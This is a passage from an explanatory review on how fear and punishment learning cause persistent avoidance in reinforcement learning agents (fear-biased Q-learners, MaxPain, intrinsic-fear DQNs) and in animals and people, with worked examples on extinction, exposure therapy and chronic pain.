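Part of the trouble when $\omega$ is 0.9 comes from the factor $1-\omega$, which shrinks every difference between action values tenfold. By the last episode, the softmax temperature is about 0.038. At that temperature, an ordinary Q-learner choosing between two moves that are not withdrawals would pick one worth 0.1 more about 93% of the time. With $\omega$ at 0.9, that falls to 56%, so a very fearful agent also chooses between these moves almost at random.

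The comparison somewhat favours the flexible agent. Mahajan and colleagues searched for good values of $\alpha_\Omega$ and $\kappa$ in each maze, using a score that rewarded low pain and few steps, but they tried only three fixed weights in this maze. They claim only that some settings ease the trade-off between safety and efficiency.

The second maze was the T-shaped one used in the fork example. The ordinary Q-learner reached its two rewards about equally often, while an agent with a strong fixed fear bias chose the reward of 0.1 over the reward of 1 behind the pain. As the bias grew, less value appeared to spread back from the larger reward, based on maps of the return from each state under the agent's actual behaviour. But that return also falls when the agent turns back more often, so the maps don't show how much of the decline comes from missing knowledge and how much from the avoidance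 itself.

A third maze offered three routes with different amounts of pain. Raising the fixed weight reduced total pain until the weight reached about 0.7. Beyond that, both pain and steps could increase again, because the agent spent much of its time in pain-free states while it looked for the goal, and the longer it searched, the more often a random misstep took it into a painful state.

### Shocks from virtual jellyfish

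Mahajan and colleagues then looked for a flexible fear bias in people. In virtual reality, 28 volunteers met jellyfish of four colours and had to touch each one or pull their hand back. One colour was safer to touch and another was safer to withdraw from. With these two, the safer action led to an electric shock 20% of the time and the other action 80%. For the first half of the 240 trials, the remaining two colours gave shocks half the time, whatever the volunteer did. Then one became safer to touch and the other safer to withdraw from.

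The volunteers received 89 shocks on average. Choosing at random would have brought about 120, and always choosing the better action would have brought about 66, so they had learned a good part of the task.

A fear bias should make people withdraw from jellyfish that they ought to touch, withdraw faster, and approach more slowly. All of these effects should weaken once people can control the outcome. Simple measures of choices and reaction times showed no statistically significant effect. The researchers point out that such measures can't distinguish a fearful withdrawal from a random one and don't account for people's general tendency to touch the jellyfish.

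The researchers therefore compared four statistical models of the choices. The simplest contained only ordinary learning. The second added a constant tendency to approach or withdraw, the third also included a fixed fear weight, and the fourth made that weight flexible. The flexible model fitted best, for choices alone and for choices and reaction times together. Its estimated fear weight fell over the session. A cautious objective such as CVaR might produce similar choices, but the researchers doubt it would explain the reaction times.

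In the models of choices alone, the constant tendency (for most people, to touch) improved the fit most, followed by making the fear weight flexible.

The bias should weaken even if its weight is fixed. While a jellyfish gives shocks half the time, its fear value approaches 0.5. Once someone always chooses the better action, the value approaches 0.2, so the push to withdraw falls by 60% under a fixed weight. The average prediction error also falls, from 0.5 to 0.32. A flexible weight that stays below its cap falls in proportion to this error, so the push to withdraw drops by 74%. The experiment has to distinguish the 74% decline from the 60% decline.

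The outcomes only became more predictable during the session, so anything else that made people less cautious over that time, such as getting used to the shocks, could also have favoured the flexible model. Mahajan and colleagues agree that a stricter test would also make some jellyfish less predictable over time. The task contained no rewards, so it can't show whether a memory of punishment persists after rewards.

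### How long a fear value lasts

Mahajan and colleagues call the fear memory "un-erasable", meaning that greater rewards can't erase it. This follows from their equations, because no reward enters the update for $V_p$. But visits without pain do erase it. With a learning rate of 0.1, each such visit removes a tenth of a state's fear value if the next state carries no fear. Ten of these visits cut a value of 1 to 0.35, and 22 cut it to 0.1. If the next state does carry fear, the value stops falling at $\gamma$ times that state's fear value.

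The fear value belongs to the fork as a whole, not to the action Right, so each trip to the left counts as a harmless visit and lowers it. A greedy agent with correct action values, a fear value of 0.5 and a fixed $\omega$ of 0.5 goes left five times, which lowers the fear value below 0.3 and gives Right the higher score again. The next painful trip raises the fear value, and the agent eventually goes right on about three trips in five. With $\omega$ at 0.9, it first goes right again after 26 trips to the left, and then does so about once in ten trips. The agent still loses reward, but it never stops choosing Right permanently.

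The researchers said in their reply to the reviewers that the fear response is "not over-written by successful avoidance in recent experience". This is true of states that the agent no longer enters, because nothing updates their values, but not of the place where the agent turns back. In a longer maze, the fear would fade at that place first, so the agent would go a little farther before turning back the next time.

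A fear value lasts only if avoidance prevents the visits that would correct it. A low action value can prevent those visits. After one trip to the right, the agent values Right at only $-0.05$, and fear may keep it from making the twenty visits it needs. The fear fades over the following trips to the left, but by the time it is gone, the low estimate is enough to keep a greedy agent away.

If the danger is real, returning brings the fear value closer to the pain the agent can actually expect, but doesn't erase the fear.

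### One system that hates pain more

A single system can also avoid Right if it is a Q-learner that multiplies every punishment by $c$. Right is then worth $0.9 - 0.5c$, so the agent prefers Left once $c$ exceeds 1.6. At $c = 2$, a greedy agent that has learned these values goes left forever, because going left gives it no new information about Right, and its avoidance is therefore more permanent than that of the agent whose fear supposedly cannot be erased.

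A reviewer of the paper objected similarly that heavier punishments in an ordinary Q-learner would probably reproduce the results in the first maze. Mahajan and colleagues accepted this possibility and don't argue that a separate fear system is necessary. Part of their case for one is that researchers know a good deal about the brain circuits for Pavlovian fear, including the amygdala, but have not reliably found a brain region that scales punishments up or down.

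With a single system, it is hard to choose the size of the penalty. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) note in *ROSARL* that too small a penalty may leave the agent entering unsafe states, while too large a penalty slows learning. They derive a suitable size from how much control the agent has over its environment and from the environment's diameter. The agent rarely knows either in advance, so their algorithm learns the penalty and the task together. Their agents learned safe policies in complex simulated control tasks.

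A single system can also become more cautious when outcomes are unpredictable. Mahajan and Seymour describe a method by Gehring and Precup that keeps a running average of the size of each action's prediction errors and favours actions with a small average. This method uses much the same signal as the flexible fear weight, but inside a single controller.

Neither design sets a hard limit on harm. With a fear value of 0.5, an $\omega$ of 0.5 and Left worth 0.1, the fearful agent prefers Right once Right's action value exceeds 0.6. If $\omega$ is 0.9, that threshold rises to 4.6. The same reviewer therefore warned that a large enough promised reward would lead the agent to its death. The researchers replied that a separate fear system gives the agent only limited protection. Mahajan and Seymour compare such a system to a weakly enforced version of the cost limit in a constrained MDP.

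### Robots that learn what not to do

The idea of learning about punishment separately came partly from robotics. Elfwing and Seymour (2017), in *Parallel Reward and Punishment Control in Humans and Robots*, introduced an algorithm called MaxPain, which learns "what to do" and "what not to do" in parallel. The first part is Q-learning on rewards alone. The second part learns the most pain that could follow each action:

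$$Q^-(s,a) \leftarrow Q^-(s,a) + \eta\left[\min(R,0) + \gamma \min_{a'} Q^-(s',a') - Q^-(s,a)\right]$$

This is pessimistic Q-learning with $w = 0$, applied only to punishments. The agent then scales the two sets of predictions and combines them to choose an action.

MaxPain's record of punishment is much harder to erase than the fear value $V_p$, because it is stored for each action in a state and not for the state as a whole. At the fork, $Q^-$ for Right is $-0.5$, and only further trips to the right can change it. The record also spreads to the moves that lead toward a danger, and it stays there even if the agent always turns back in time. If a move into the danger gives $-1$ and the discount factor is 0.9, a move that brings the agent next to the danger has a value of $-0.9$, and the move before that $-0.81$. The values of $V_p$ along the same path would fade to zero.

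Elfwing and Seymour tested MaxPain in a grid world and in a version of the mountain car problem, in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. They report that the method made early exploration and learning much safer. Wang, Elfwing and Uchibe (2021) extended it to deep neural networks and to a small wheeled robot, the TurtleBot, which found its way through mazes using a camera and a laser scanner. According to Mahajan and Seymour, learning to avoid pain early helped the robot reach its goals later.

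In *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Uchibe (2026) explain that the cautious part of such an agent often dominates its behaviour, so the agent avoids pain and the part that learns about punishment gets too little data. They split the *replay buffer*, a store of past experience from which a network keeps learning, in two. A step goes into the punishment buffer if a pain-seeking agent would have been much more likely to take it than a reward-seeking one. In a simulated maze with three rooms, this split gave the agent a much clearer map of the painful areas and left its map of rewards almost unchanged.

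Wang and Uchibe also let the two parts influence each other while they learn. In the reward-seeking policy, the probability of an action is proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{avoid}}(a \mid s)\; e^{\eta^+ Q^+(s,a)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{avoid}}$ is the policy that avoids pain, $Q^+$ is the value learned from rewards alone, and $\eta^+$ sets how much that value counts. Suppose the pain-avoiding policy goes right 10% of the time, and $Q^+$ is 0.9 for Right and 0.1 for Left. With $\eta^+$ at 1, the reward-seeking policy goes right 20% of the time. With $\eta^+$ at 5, it does so 86% of the time.

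This formula could itself cause permanent avoidance. If the pain-avoiding policy gives an action a probability of zero, the result is zero however large the reward. Early in learning, the policies can become overconfident from very little evidence. Wang and Uchibe therefore mix each of them with random choice before using it in the formula. With a 30% share of random choice and four actions, every action enters the formula with a probability of at least 7.5%. In their grid-world tests, the mixing produced a better balance between reaching the goal quickly and avoiding collisions.

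They compared the full method with three others on a simulated TurtleBot in three mazes. An ordinary deep Q-learner took the longest routes and had the most collisions. An earlier successor to MaxPain, in which the two parts learned independently, reduced collisions quickly at first, but its collision rate varied more in the hardest maze. The new method learned slightly more slowly at the start but was steadier later. It may have had a small advantage, because Wang and Uchibe tried several settings for it in this study, while the other methods used the best settings from earlier work.

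### Networks that forget what they avoid

An agent that stores its values in a table doesn't forget a danger while avoiding it, because each update changes only the entry for the action it took. A *deep Q-network*, or DQN, computes all its values with a single neural network, so training it on one state can change its estimates for others, including states it hasn't visited for a long time.

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) describes the opposite of permanent avoidance, in which an agent keeps returning to a catastrophe it had learned to avoid. Once the network learns to avoid the catastrophe, new examples of it stop arriving, and the old ones drop out of the replay buffer or become a tiny share of it. The network's estimates then drift until the agent walks into the same catastrophe again. A larger penalty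 doesn't solve the problem, because the penalty disappears from the training data along with the examples.

They built a simple game, Adventure Seeker, to show the effect. A player on a hill can step left or right, with a little random noise. Its position runs from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, and each turn gives a reward equal to the position. The player dies if it goes past either end. A player that stays near 0.9 collects a total reward of about 900 in a thousand turns, while one that starts in the middle and always steps right collects about 38 and falls off after about 50 turns. The DQN quickly learned a good policy, but with continued training it ended up always stepping right. In Cart-Pole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the DQN also kept having catastrophes at a steady rate.

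The same forgetting could in principle help an agent that wrongly avoids something good, since its low estimate might drift upward until the agent tries that thing again. But the agent would have no control over which learned avoidance it forgot, so it could also start repeating actions that it was right to avoid.

Lipton and colleagues' remedy is *intrinsic fear*, a second network that estimates the probability $F(s)$ that state $s$ will soon lead to a catastrophe. It learns from two permanent stores. Whenever a catastrophe happens, the last few states before it go into a danger store, and earlier states go into a safe store. Each training batch takes half its examples from each. The agent then subtracts a penalty from the target for its action values:

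$$y = r + \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - \lambda\, F(s')$$

The fear factor $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. If one example in a thousand shows a danger, only about one in 31 ordinary random batches of 32 would contain any, while the fear network trains on 16 in every batch. Because the danger store never drops anything, the network can keep training on a past catastrophe without the agent having to repeat it.

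In Adventure Seeker, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped dying within 14 runs. In Cart-Pole, some agents still failed often when the danger store held only the last few states before a fall, because by then it was too late to save the pole. Lipton and colleagues extended the store to 20 states. They also showed the ordinary DQN more examples of catastrophes, which did not help.

They then tested the agents on three Atari games, counting each lost life as a catastrophe. Agents with intrinsic fear scored higher than the ordinary DQN in all three. They also lost fewer lives in Asteroids, but in Seaquest they lost about as many as the DQN. The researchers suggest that the Seaquest agents may have found ways to trade lives for points. In Freeway, where a chicken must cross a busy road, the DQN never scored within the time allowed, while the agent with intrinsic fear learned to cross. *Avoiding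 Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) also uses memory for this purpose, with an agent that estimates its fear by recalling earlier interactions.

A danger store that never discards states can also keep the estimated danger of a state too high for too long. Suppose the danger store holds 100 states and the safe store 100,000. One state appears once in the first and 1,000 times in the second, so it has led to a catastrophe about once in a thousand visits. It makes up 1% of each store, and since training draws equally from both, a well-trained network will estimate the danger at 50%. Harmless visits lower this estimate only if they make up a growing share of the safe store.

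Lipton and colleagues prove that the penalty lowers reward only slightly if designers label the right states as dangerous. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of its time in danger states, the penalty lowers the average reward per step by at most $\lambda\epsilon$. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the loss is at most 0.005.

The guarantee is of little use if the best route runs through a state that the designers have labelled a catastrophe. If they give that label to the loss of 0.5 at the fork, the best policy meets a danger on every trip. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a fully trained fear network lowers the value of Right from 0.4 to about $-0.1$, so the agent goes left and gives up 0.3 per trip. It keeps going left even after it has learned about the reward of 1, because the fear network retains every example of the loss.

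## How avoidance lasts and ends in animals and people

The simulated agents keep avoiding a danger as long as their stored values favour avoidance. With animals, an experimenter can switch off the danger and count how many trials pass before the animal stops avoiding it.

### Dogs that went on jumping

In 1953, Solomon, Kamin and Wynne trained dogs to jump over a barrier when a signal came on. If a dog did not jump in time, it received a strong electric shock. Solomon (1964) recalls that many of the dogs needed only 5 to 15 training trials before they began to jump reliably.

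The experimenters then turned the shock off for good and kept giving the signal. The dogs kept jumping throughout 200 test trials, and the response showed no sign of weakening. Each jump took the dog away from the place where it could have learned that the shock was off.

The researchers also timed the bodily signs of fear. About ten trials after training ended, the dogs were jumping before those signs appeared, so they were not jumping to escape a fear that their bodies already showed.

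The dogs' jumping is *active* avoidance, in which an animal does something to prevent harm. The agent that stops going right at the fork shows *passive* avoidance, because it refrains from a harmful action. In a standard laboratory test of passive avoidance, a rat moves from a bright compartment to the dark one that rats prefer and gets a shock there. It then tends to stay in the bright compartment.

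### What reinforces an action when nothing happens

A dog that jumps in time receives no food and no shock. Psychologists found it hard to say what rewarded the jump, because dogs ordinarily aren't being shocked, for example when they are asleep.

In avoidance experiments, the animal's own action cancels the shock, whereas Pavlov's dogs got their food whether or not they salivated. Early researchers still treated avoidance as a reflex, like the dogs' salivation. Krypotos, Effting and colleagues (2015) explain in *Avoidance learning* that the behaviourists of the time would not accept an event that never happened as the cause of behaviour.

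Orval Mowrer's *two-factor theory* proposed an explanation for how avoiding a shock can be rewarding. The animal first learns to fear the signal, because shock follows it. It then learns to jump, because jumping takes it away from the signal and reduces the fear. The drop in fear is an actual event and serves as the reward, while the absence of shock is a by-product.

Reinforcement learning gives a similar account without requiring the animal to feel fear. The rat model in *Using signals associated with safety in avoidance learning* learns from prediction errors, as a Q-learning agent does. A shock counts as $-4$ or $-8$, depending on the simulated rat's sex, and pressing the lever that prevents it counts as $-0.2$ for the effort.

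Suppose the signal predicts a value of $-4$. The rat presses the lever, no shock comes, and it expects nothing bad afterwards. The prediction error, which is the outcome plus the new prediction minus the old one, is $-0.2 + 0 + 4 = 3.8$, so a slightly unpleasant outcome counts as a large gain. *Safety out of control* interprets two-factor theory this way. The learner's critic learns how bad the signal is, and its actor repeats actions that lead to positive prediction errors.

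The gain shrinks as the rat learns to press. Once it presses reliably, the signal predicts only the effort of pressing, $-0.2$, and another press produces no error. If the rat then fails to press and no shock comes, the error is just 0.2. This error, which teaches the rat that pressing is unnecessary, is 19 times smaller than the one that first taught it to press. The difference helps explain why animals can learn avoidance in a few trials and take hundreds to lose it.

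Dopamine, a brain chemical that carries signals resembling prediction errors, seems to be involved in avoidance. Drugs that block it interfere with avoidance learning, so drug researchers once used avoidance tasks to screen for antipsychotics. *On the role of subsecond dopamine release in conditioned avoidance* sets out a theory that dopamine release drops at the warning signal early in training, when the frightened animal tends to freeze. Later the signal comes to predict safety, and release rises. If that is right, the dogs' signal had become a cue for a routine that ended well, and they no longer needed fear to carry it out.

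Some other findings fit the two-factor theory less well. Rats learn to avoid shocks that come at fixed intervals with no signal, although the passage of time could serve as one. People can also acquire a tendency to avoid something without relief as a reward. Krypotos and colleagues showed volunteers one shape that was always followed by a shock and another that never was, then removed the electrodes. In a reaction-time task, the volunteers were still quicker to avoid the first shape and approach the second than to do the reverse, though their responses had no effect on either.

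### Avoidance that fades by itself

Some avoidance ends without help. *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* (Moutoussis, Shahar and colleagues, 2018) describes rodents that received unavoidable shocks about ten seconds after a light came on. The experimenters then gave the animals a way over a barrier and, at the same moment, turned off the shocks. Over the next 20 trials, the rodents jumped sooner and sooner. They were learning to avoid a shock that no longer existed, which makes sense if the reward for jumping depends on the shock the animal expects.

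The rodents kept jumping for many trials, but their avoidance faded. After 270 trials, when the shock would once have arrived, they were still on the side where they used to receive it.

The animals stopped jumping because they occasionally jumped a little late and spent a few seconds in a part of the trial they usually skipped. Nothing bad happened, so that part became less frightening and they waited that long more often. They jumped later and later until they no longer jumped at all.

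A rough calculation shows why this takes so long. Suppose an animal lingers on one trial in 20, and loses a tenth of its remaining fear each time it lingers unharmed. Its fear halves after seven such trials, which take about 140 trials to accumulate. If the animal could not jump at all, it would have to stay on every trial, and its fear would halve in seven.

If the dogs' avoidance had declined as slowly as the rodents' did, 200 trials would have been too few to show it. But the species and procedures differed, so we can't infer from the rodent results when the dogs would have stopped.

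How long avoidance lasts also depends on the type of response. In one experiment that Solomon reviews, 30 dogs had to flex a forepaw to avoid shock, and they needed roughly 200 to 600 trials to do it 20 times in a row. Rats trained on a similar reflex never exceeded 30% success. Each avoided shock weakened their response, and a few shocks temporarily restored it. With running in a circular maze, by contrast, each success made the next more likely. Solomon generalises that responses animals learn quickly, such as jumping a barrier, are also slow to disappear.

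Punishing avoidance may make it last longer. Solomon describes an experiment by Carlsmith, who trained some rats to run from shock and others to run from a loud horn, then punished them for running. The rats stopped running sooner when the punishment differed from the original threat. A rat that is shocked for running from shock gets new evidence that shocks still occur.

An animal also returns more readily when it has a reason to. Rats that have learned to run down an alley for food, and then get a shock near the goal, hang back or start toward the food without reaching it. If the shocks stop, they eventually run again. The dogs, by contrast, gave up nothing of value by jumping. *Intersect between brain mechanisms of conditioned threat, active avoidance, and reward* makes the general point that an animal that gives up little by avoiding a threat has little reason to test whether the threat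 is still real.

### Why patients may not follow the rodents

Moutoussis and colleagues note that avoidance fades slowly in rodents but doesn't seem to do so in psychiatric disorders. This is odd, because people don't always manage to avoid what they fear either. Someone who fears coffee shops will sometimes end up in one, and nothing terrible will happen.

By Bayes' rule, each such visit should help. Let $p$ be the person's belief that the place is harmless, and let $q$ be the chance of an uneventful visit if it is dangerous. After one uneventful visit, the belief becomes

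$$\frac{p}{p + q(1-p)}$$

which is larger than $p$ whenever $p$ is above zero and both $p$ and $q$ are below one. Suppose $p$ starts at 10%. If a dangerous place would cause harm on half of all visits, eight uneventful visits bring the belief above 95%. If it would cause harm on one visit in 20, that takes 101 visits. Fears of rare disasters should therefore last much longer than fears of common ones, but both should shrink.

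Avoidance can nearly stop this process, since a person who never enters the feared place gets no evidence about it. Moutoussis and colleagues argue that avoidance can't explain why fears *grow* while a disorder develops, when people still make many uneventful visits. They suggest that some people count such visits as near misses. A woman who feels anxious in a coffee shop and leaves unharmed may conclude that something bad almost happened, which strengthens her belief in the danger.

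Some of the support for this idea comes from gamblers. Near misses, which are losses that resemble wins, can encourage them to bet more and activate some of the same brain regions as actual wins. For anxiety, the idea is still mostly a hypothesis. Moutoussis and colleagues propose testing it with a reversed slot-machine task, in which the near misses are large losses that almost occurred.

### Avoiding a punishment that no longer counts

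People may also keep avoiding something after being told plainly that it no longer matters. In *Humans perseverate on punishment avoidance goals in multigoal reinforcement learning*, Sharp, Russek and colleagues (2022) tested this with 192 people online. On each of 160 trials, participants chose between two pictures. Either picture could produce a gold circle, a black circle, both or neither, with probabilities that drifted over time.

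Before each choice, the screen showed the goal for that trial. Either the gold circle earned a point or the black circle lost one, and the remaining circle was worth nothing. (The colours varied between participants.) The goal changed on about 42% of trials and stayed on screen while participants decided, so they didn't have to remember it.

Participants only partly managed to ignore the black circle when it was harmless, as a fully flexible player would. Sharp and colleagues used trials on which the goal had just changed to measure how much the previous trial's circles influenced the next choice regardless of the goal. The regression weight was 0.33 for the punishing circle, with an interval from 0.20 to 0.45, and about 0.11 for the rewarding circle, with an interval that included zero. Participants also put more effort into seeking reward when reward trials became more common, but didn't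 relax their avoidance when punishment trials became rarer.

Participants saw what both pictures would have produced, so missing data can't explain this difference the way they explain the hot stove effect. General confusion and forgetfulness also seem unlikely explanations, because they should have affected both goals about equally. The researchers had excluded 56 people, most of them because the way they treated the circles suggested they had misunderstood the task, but the difference became larger when the analysis included nearly everyone.

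Ignoring the goal in this way saves effort. In simulations, a player who always avoided the punishing circle but sought reward flexibly escaped as many punishments as a fully flexible player, but missed some rewards. Someone who mainly wants to avoid losses could therefore be quite satisfied with this shortcut.

The experiment measured carry-over between goals within a single session, with points at stake, so it doesn't show that anyone would avoid something for months. The link to anxiety is also weak. People who worried more tended to persist more in avoiding punishment, but the relationship was not statistically significant on its own ($p = 0.16$). It reached $p = 0.04$ after the researchers controlled for other symptoms and strategies, and a stricter correction for multiple tests raised that to 0.08.

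### Blocking the way out

Avoidance may last because it keeps people from getting the evidence that would end it, so a therapist can ask a patient to stay in a situation they fear. In *exposure with response prevention*, patients enter such situations gradually and refrain from whatever they usually do there to feel safe. This therapy is the first-line treatment for adult obsessive-compulsive disorder in England.

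Moutoussis and colleagues simulated this with the same kind of model that reproduced the rodents' behaviour. Without intervention, the simulated animal avoided so efficiently that its fear of the later part of the trial barely changed. They then removed the option to jump and kept the shock off. During these trials, the fear only had to fall far enough that the animal would not jump immediately once it could jump again, because ordinary experience then reduced the remaining fear. Similarly, a greedy agent at the fork needs a push towards Right that lasts until its estimate for Right exceeds its estimate for Left.

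In *Prolonged avoidance training exacerbates OCD-like behaviors in a rodent model*, rats trained for either 8 or 20 days to step onto a platform when a tone signaled a coming shock. For the next four days, the tone came without a shock and a clear barrier blocked the platform. Both groups froze about equally at first, but by the fourth day the rats trained for 20 days were freezing more, and their avoidance was more persistent. They also pressed a bar less often, even before the tone began, so blocking the platform seems to have left them anxious in general.

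Avoidance can also persist after fear of the tone has mostly faded. *Persistent active avoidance correlates with activity in prelimbic cortex and ventral striatum* reports an experiment in which rats heard the tone without shock, and with the platform removed, until the tone hardly interrupted any rat's bar pressing. This took three daily sessions for 45% of the rats, four for 23% and five for 32%. When the platform was put back the next day, some rats still used it when the tone played.

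These rats may have learned that the tone was harmless in a box without a platform, which is little evidence about a box with one. A similar problem could explain why some patients improve in therapy but not at home. Moutoussis and colleagues call their version *overaccommodation* and liken it to explanations of why extinguished fear returns. In such explanations, the patient stores the safe experiences as belonging to a new situation, such as the therapist's office, and keeps the old belief about everywhere else. Old fears can return with time alone or after unrelated stress, well after a person has learned to behave differently. This is hard to explain if exposure overwrites the old value, as a Q-learning update would.

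Therapists have usually kept patients in the feared situation until their anxiety drops. This practice follows from two-factor theory, because leaving at the height of fear would bring relief and so reward the escape. But Krypotos and colleagues cite studies by Rachman, De Silva and others in which patients improved about as much whether they left with their fear high or low. These results count against the idea that fear must subside during each session, and fit better with the view that exposure works through what patients find out.

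### Finding out at a distance

Patients can sometimes get the evidence without facing the full threat. Moutoussis and colleagues describe a woman they call Susie, who avoided coffee shops because she believed that all the customers were very well dressed and that people would mock her looks. In therapy she agreed to a *behavioural experiment*, in which a patient rates a specific belief and then does something that could prove it wrong. She stood out of sight near a coffee shop for an hour and noted what people wore. Most were casually dressed, and she said this alone gave her the courage to start going in.

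One case can't show how often this works, but it resembles the test proposed for the two agents at the fork, since Susie's behaviour changed when she got the missing facts. Most of the trapped learners who watched a perfect partner in the bee task stayed trapped, but they had to work out the partner's rule from its choices, while Susie had one precise belief to check and could see the answer.

Mahajan and Seymour point out that watching others is far safer than making the same mistakes oneself. It can also create fear. A child who has had no early loss with dogs may still learn to avoid them by seeing someone else shrink from one or by being warned that they attack people.

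Another possible remedy is learning that one can control the outcome. The pessimistic agents of Zorowitz and colleagues avoided harmless places because they expected to choose badly later, so experience of choosing well ought to help them. In rats, however, past control over a danger didn't make it easier to learn that the danger had gone. *A history of avoidance does not impact extinction learning in male rats* compared rats that had learned to avoid shocks with yoked partners, which had no control over the shocks they received. In three experiments, fear faded similarly in both groups over two to four days of tones without shock. On the first day of one experiment, the rats that had been in control even interrupted their lever pressing more. The experiments measured how fast fear of the tone faded, not whether the rats expected to choose badly later, so they don't test the pessimistic model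 directly.

### Testing an injury

Avoidance after an injury is usually correct at first. Someone with a sprained ankle, for example, should rest it. But the ankle heals during the rest, so a low estimate of how much weight it can bear goes out of date, even if it was accurate when it was made. In a standard bandit problem, by contrast, an arm doesn't improve while the player avoids it.

In the fear-avoidance account of chronic pain, some people take continuing pain as a sign of continuing damage, become afraid of movement and avoid it. They lose strength and fitness, movement becomes harder, and they get few chances to learn that moving is safe.

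Mahajan and Seymour treat injury as a problem of self-preservation, which they distinguish from exploring a dangerous world. An injured animal has to infer the state of its own body, and investigating the injury is part of managing it. In 2026, Mahajan, Dayan and Seymour developed this idea into a model in which probing an injury carries a penalty but gives the animal information.

It can make sense to do something that hurts and does not help an injury heal, if it reveals whether the injury has healed. Suppose, with invented figures, that each day of walking normally is worth 1 on a healed ankle and $-10$ on an injured one, while resting is worth 0. Taking a few careful steps causes pain worth $-0.5$ and reveals whether the ankle has healed. If a person is 80% sure that it has, walking normally is worth $0.8 - 2 = -1.2$ on the first day, so resting is better. Taking the careful steps is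 better still, because with $N$ days ahead the test is worth $0.8N - 0.5$. Even if the person is only 10% sure, the test is better than resting when more than five days remain.

A person who never tests an injured ankle can keep resting it indefinitely after it has healed, because they have no data showing that it has recovered. Graded exposure, in which they put weight on the ankle a little at a time, should help.

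Testing more often does not help if pain is a poor sign of injury. Suppose a healed ankle has become so sensitive that it hurts on 80% of tests, compared with 90% for an injured one, so a painful test provides almost no information. Starting from even odds, someone who knew these figures would be only 53% sure of an injury after one painful test, and 76% sure after ten in a row. But someone who assumed that healed ankles hurt on just 10% of tests would be 90% sure after the first. Each painful test would further convince this person to stay off the ankle, and exposure may fail until they learn that pain can continue after the tissue has healed.

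These results come from a model and don't show how many patients are in either position. Clinicians can measure how much a patient moves, how much it hurts and how much damage the patient expects. To estimate the value a patient places on finding out, or the chance of pain they would expect from a healthy joint, clinicians have to ask questions or fit a model to the patient's choices. They could try to tell the two kinds of patient apart by recording how much damage each expects before and after a graded series of movements. If the movements hurt but do no harm, a patient who had only stopped testing should expect less damage afterwards, while one who misreads pain may expect more.
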